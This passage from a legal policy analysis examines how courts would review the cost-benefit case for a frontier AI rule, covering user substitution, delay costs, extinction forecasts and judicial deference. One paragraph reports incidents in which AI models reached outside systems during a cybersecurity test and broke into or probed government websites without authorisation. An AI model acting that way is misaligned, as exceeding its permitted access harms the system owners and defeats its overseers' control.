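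A better counterpart is that users may move to a more dangerous model. Suppose a model's risk of contributing to a catastrophe is proportional to how much people use it. The duties halve the designated model's risk for the same amount of use, but a quarter of its users switch to an undesignated competitor. Total risk still falls unless the competitor is at least 2.5 times as dangerous, for the same amount of use, as the designated model was before the duties. It could be if it has few safeguards or its developer is abroad and beyond the agency's reach. The agency could reduce the problem by imposing the same duties on every model with similar abilities.

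Delay can also weaken defences. The order of June 2026 encourages developers and operators of critical infrastructure to work with the government to find and repair software flaws. A model that helps attackers find flaws may also help defenders, so holding it back for two months could leave some flaws unrepaired for longer. The agency could respond by giving defenders early access while the tests continue. Outside testing also carries a smaller risk, because each person given access to the weights might leak them.

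FSOC argued that MetLife's expenses had nothing to do with risk. An agency could not make that argument about either of these effects, because both bear directly on the chance of a catastrophe. It would have to address them under any of the three wordings, even the one that excludes cost.

### The evidence available in 2026

An agency could cite actual incidents as well as theory. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which one of its Claude models had reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test. Google and OpenAI also made disclosures, and OpenAI's models had broken into or probed American and Australian government websites without authorisation. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and announced that it would not release its newest one because of safety concerns.

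These incidents resemble the two train derailments in *Sierra Club*. They are good evidence that models will again act outside their limits, but much weaker evidence of how often this would lead to a catastrophe. Still, a developer that had withheld its own model as unsafe would find it hard to argue in court that the danger was imaginary. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed staff warnings about weak oversight to keep releases on schedule. That report would help the agency argue that voluntary controls are not enough.

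Developers' own risk reports would be harder to use. Developers know the most about their models, but they choose what to test and what to publish. The FRONTIER Act would add reports by independent verifiers but exempt them from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. An agency that based a rule on undisclosed reports would risk repeating the SEC's mistake in the second mutual-fund case, when it used material the public had not been able to comment on. The agency should at least publish a summary detailed enough for outsiders to criticise.

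Experts have estimated the probability of disaster, but rarely for the event that a rule would address. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 12 percent chance that, before 2100, AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within a few years. The median superforecaster, a person with a record of accurate predictions, gave about 2 percent. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, those chances are roughly 0.16 and 0.03 percent a year.

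Such a disaster might kill 34 million Americans, a loss of $340 trillion at $10 million per life. If the hypothetical duties removed a fifth of the risk, they would break even at a starting risk of about 0.003 percent a year, far below either estimate. But both estimates cover every AI system for the rest of the century. If the designated model carried only a hundredth of the yearly risk, neither estimate would be high enough for the duties to break even. A challenger would therefore have more reason to dispute the share of the danger that comes from one model in one year than to dispute the forecasts.

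RAND, a research organisation, published a report in October 2025 on what must be true for measures against AI risk to justify their costs. An agency could sensibly organise its record around the same question, because this would show which assumptions decide the result, but judges would still want reasons to believe them.

In August 2026 Carpenter proposed supporting such assumptions by pricing hypothetical AI disasters the way insurers price terrorism. The firms that model terrorism for insurers draw up many possible attacks, calculate the damage from each, and rely partly on specialists to judge how likely each attack is. Using this approach for AI would give an agency a published method and a set of scenarios that opponents could test one by one. Insurers also have a reason to be careful, because they lose money if they charge too little.

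The comparison with terrorism insurance has limits. Although terrorism has a long record of attacks, many insurers stopped covering it after September 2001, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share the largest losses. Prices in a market with that support partly leave out the extreme disasters that matter most for AI. An agency could use the scenarios and damage figures with some confidence, but should treat the prices as a low estimate of the total danger.

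### The cost of delay and lost innovation

Compliance costs would probably be the easiest to estimate, because developers know what they spend on testing and security and would willingly tell the agency. If the agency asked for these figures, it would have to address the ones it received. The Fifth Circuit faulted the SEC for failing to address such comments on its share buyback rule.

The industry's strongest argument concerns delay. In the hypothetical, delay costs ten times as much as compliance, and the cost falls on people who never took part in the rulemaking. If better diagnosis and faster drug research with the new model would save 1,200 lives a year, a two-month delay would lead to 200 deaths, a loss of $2 billion at $10 million per life. A developer could argue that the agency was sacrificing patients' lives to prevent an attack that had never happened, and that each delay also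 postpones the models that would have built on this one. Scalia's definition of cost in *Michigan* includes any disadvantage of a rule, so the agency could not dismiss these losses on the ground that they fall on third parties.

This is a serious argument, but it also depends on forecasts. Nobody has observed the lives that an unreleased model would save, and users would still have the previous model during the delay. Some of what a delayed developer loses goes to its competitors, so that part is not a loss to society. A judge who called the agency's forecast of disaster speculative should be equally sceptical of the developer's forecast of benefits.

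Both sides would have to keep their assumptions consistent, which the SEC failed to do in its proxy access rule. An agency would contradict itself if it assumed that a model could bring down the power grid but that people would lose nothing by going without it for two months. Likewise, a developer could hardly claim that the same model would transform medicine but would give an attacker no significant help.

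OpenAI's decision to withhold a model suggests that developers can sometimes tolerate delay, though a company that chooses when to pause probably loses less than one that must wait for an agency. Londono favours light regulation that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. An agency could partly achieve this by setting a deadline for the testers and letting the developer release the model if they missed it. Because the deadline would cap the delay, the agency could give a court an upper limit on the rule's largest cost.

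### How lenient would judges be?

In early 2024 there was good reason to expect courts to review the analysis behind a frontier AI rule leniently. Most challenges to regulations did not reach the details of a cost-benefit analysis. When they did, judges usually accepted a disputed assumption if the agency had given a reason for it. The D.C. Circuit had also excused the CFTC from quantifying how much its rule would help prevent a financial crisis, which was about the closest parallel to an AI catastrophe in the case law at the time.

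The rulings since then support part of that expectation. In the summer of 2025 the SEC lost two cases over economic analysis, one for leaving out a combined effect and one for relying on old figures. The FTC lost a case for skipping a required document. Neither agency lost because a judge disagreed with its estimate of an uncertain danger. In *Seven County* the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies on how deeply to study environmental effects, and in August 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to require that EPA be certain of harm before listing PFOA and PFOS.

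The expectation was too optimistic in other respects. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide independently whether "appropriate" includes cost or whether a risk is "material". The Fifth Circuit has also become a much harder court for agencies. In its 2023 decisions on buybacks and charter boats, it required agencies to show a genuine problem and benefits that outweigh costs. In September 2026 it cancelled EPA's methylene chloride rule, partly because EPA had not supported an assumption about protective equipment. Such an assumption is far easier to check than one about how an attacker would use an AI model.

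An agency that published its scenarios, gave honest ranges and answered the argument about delay would probably win in the D.C. Circuit under any of the three wordings. In the Fifth Circuit it would have a reasonable chance only if the statute clearly excluded cost, or if it could point to real incidents that came close to the disaster it feared.
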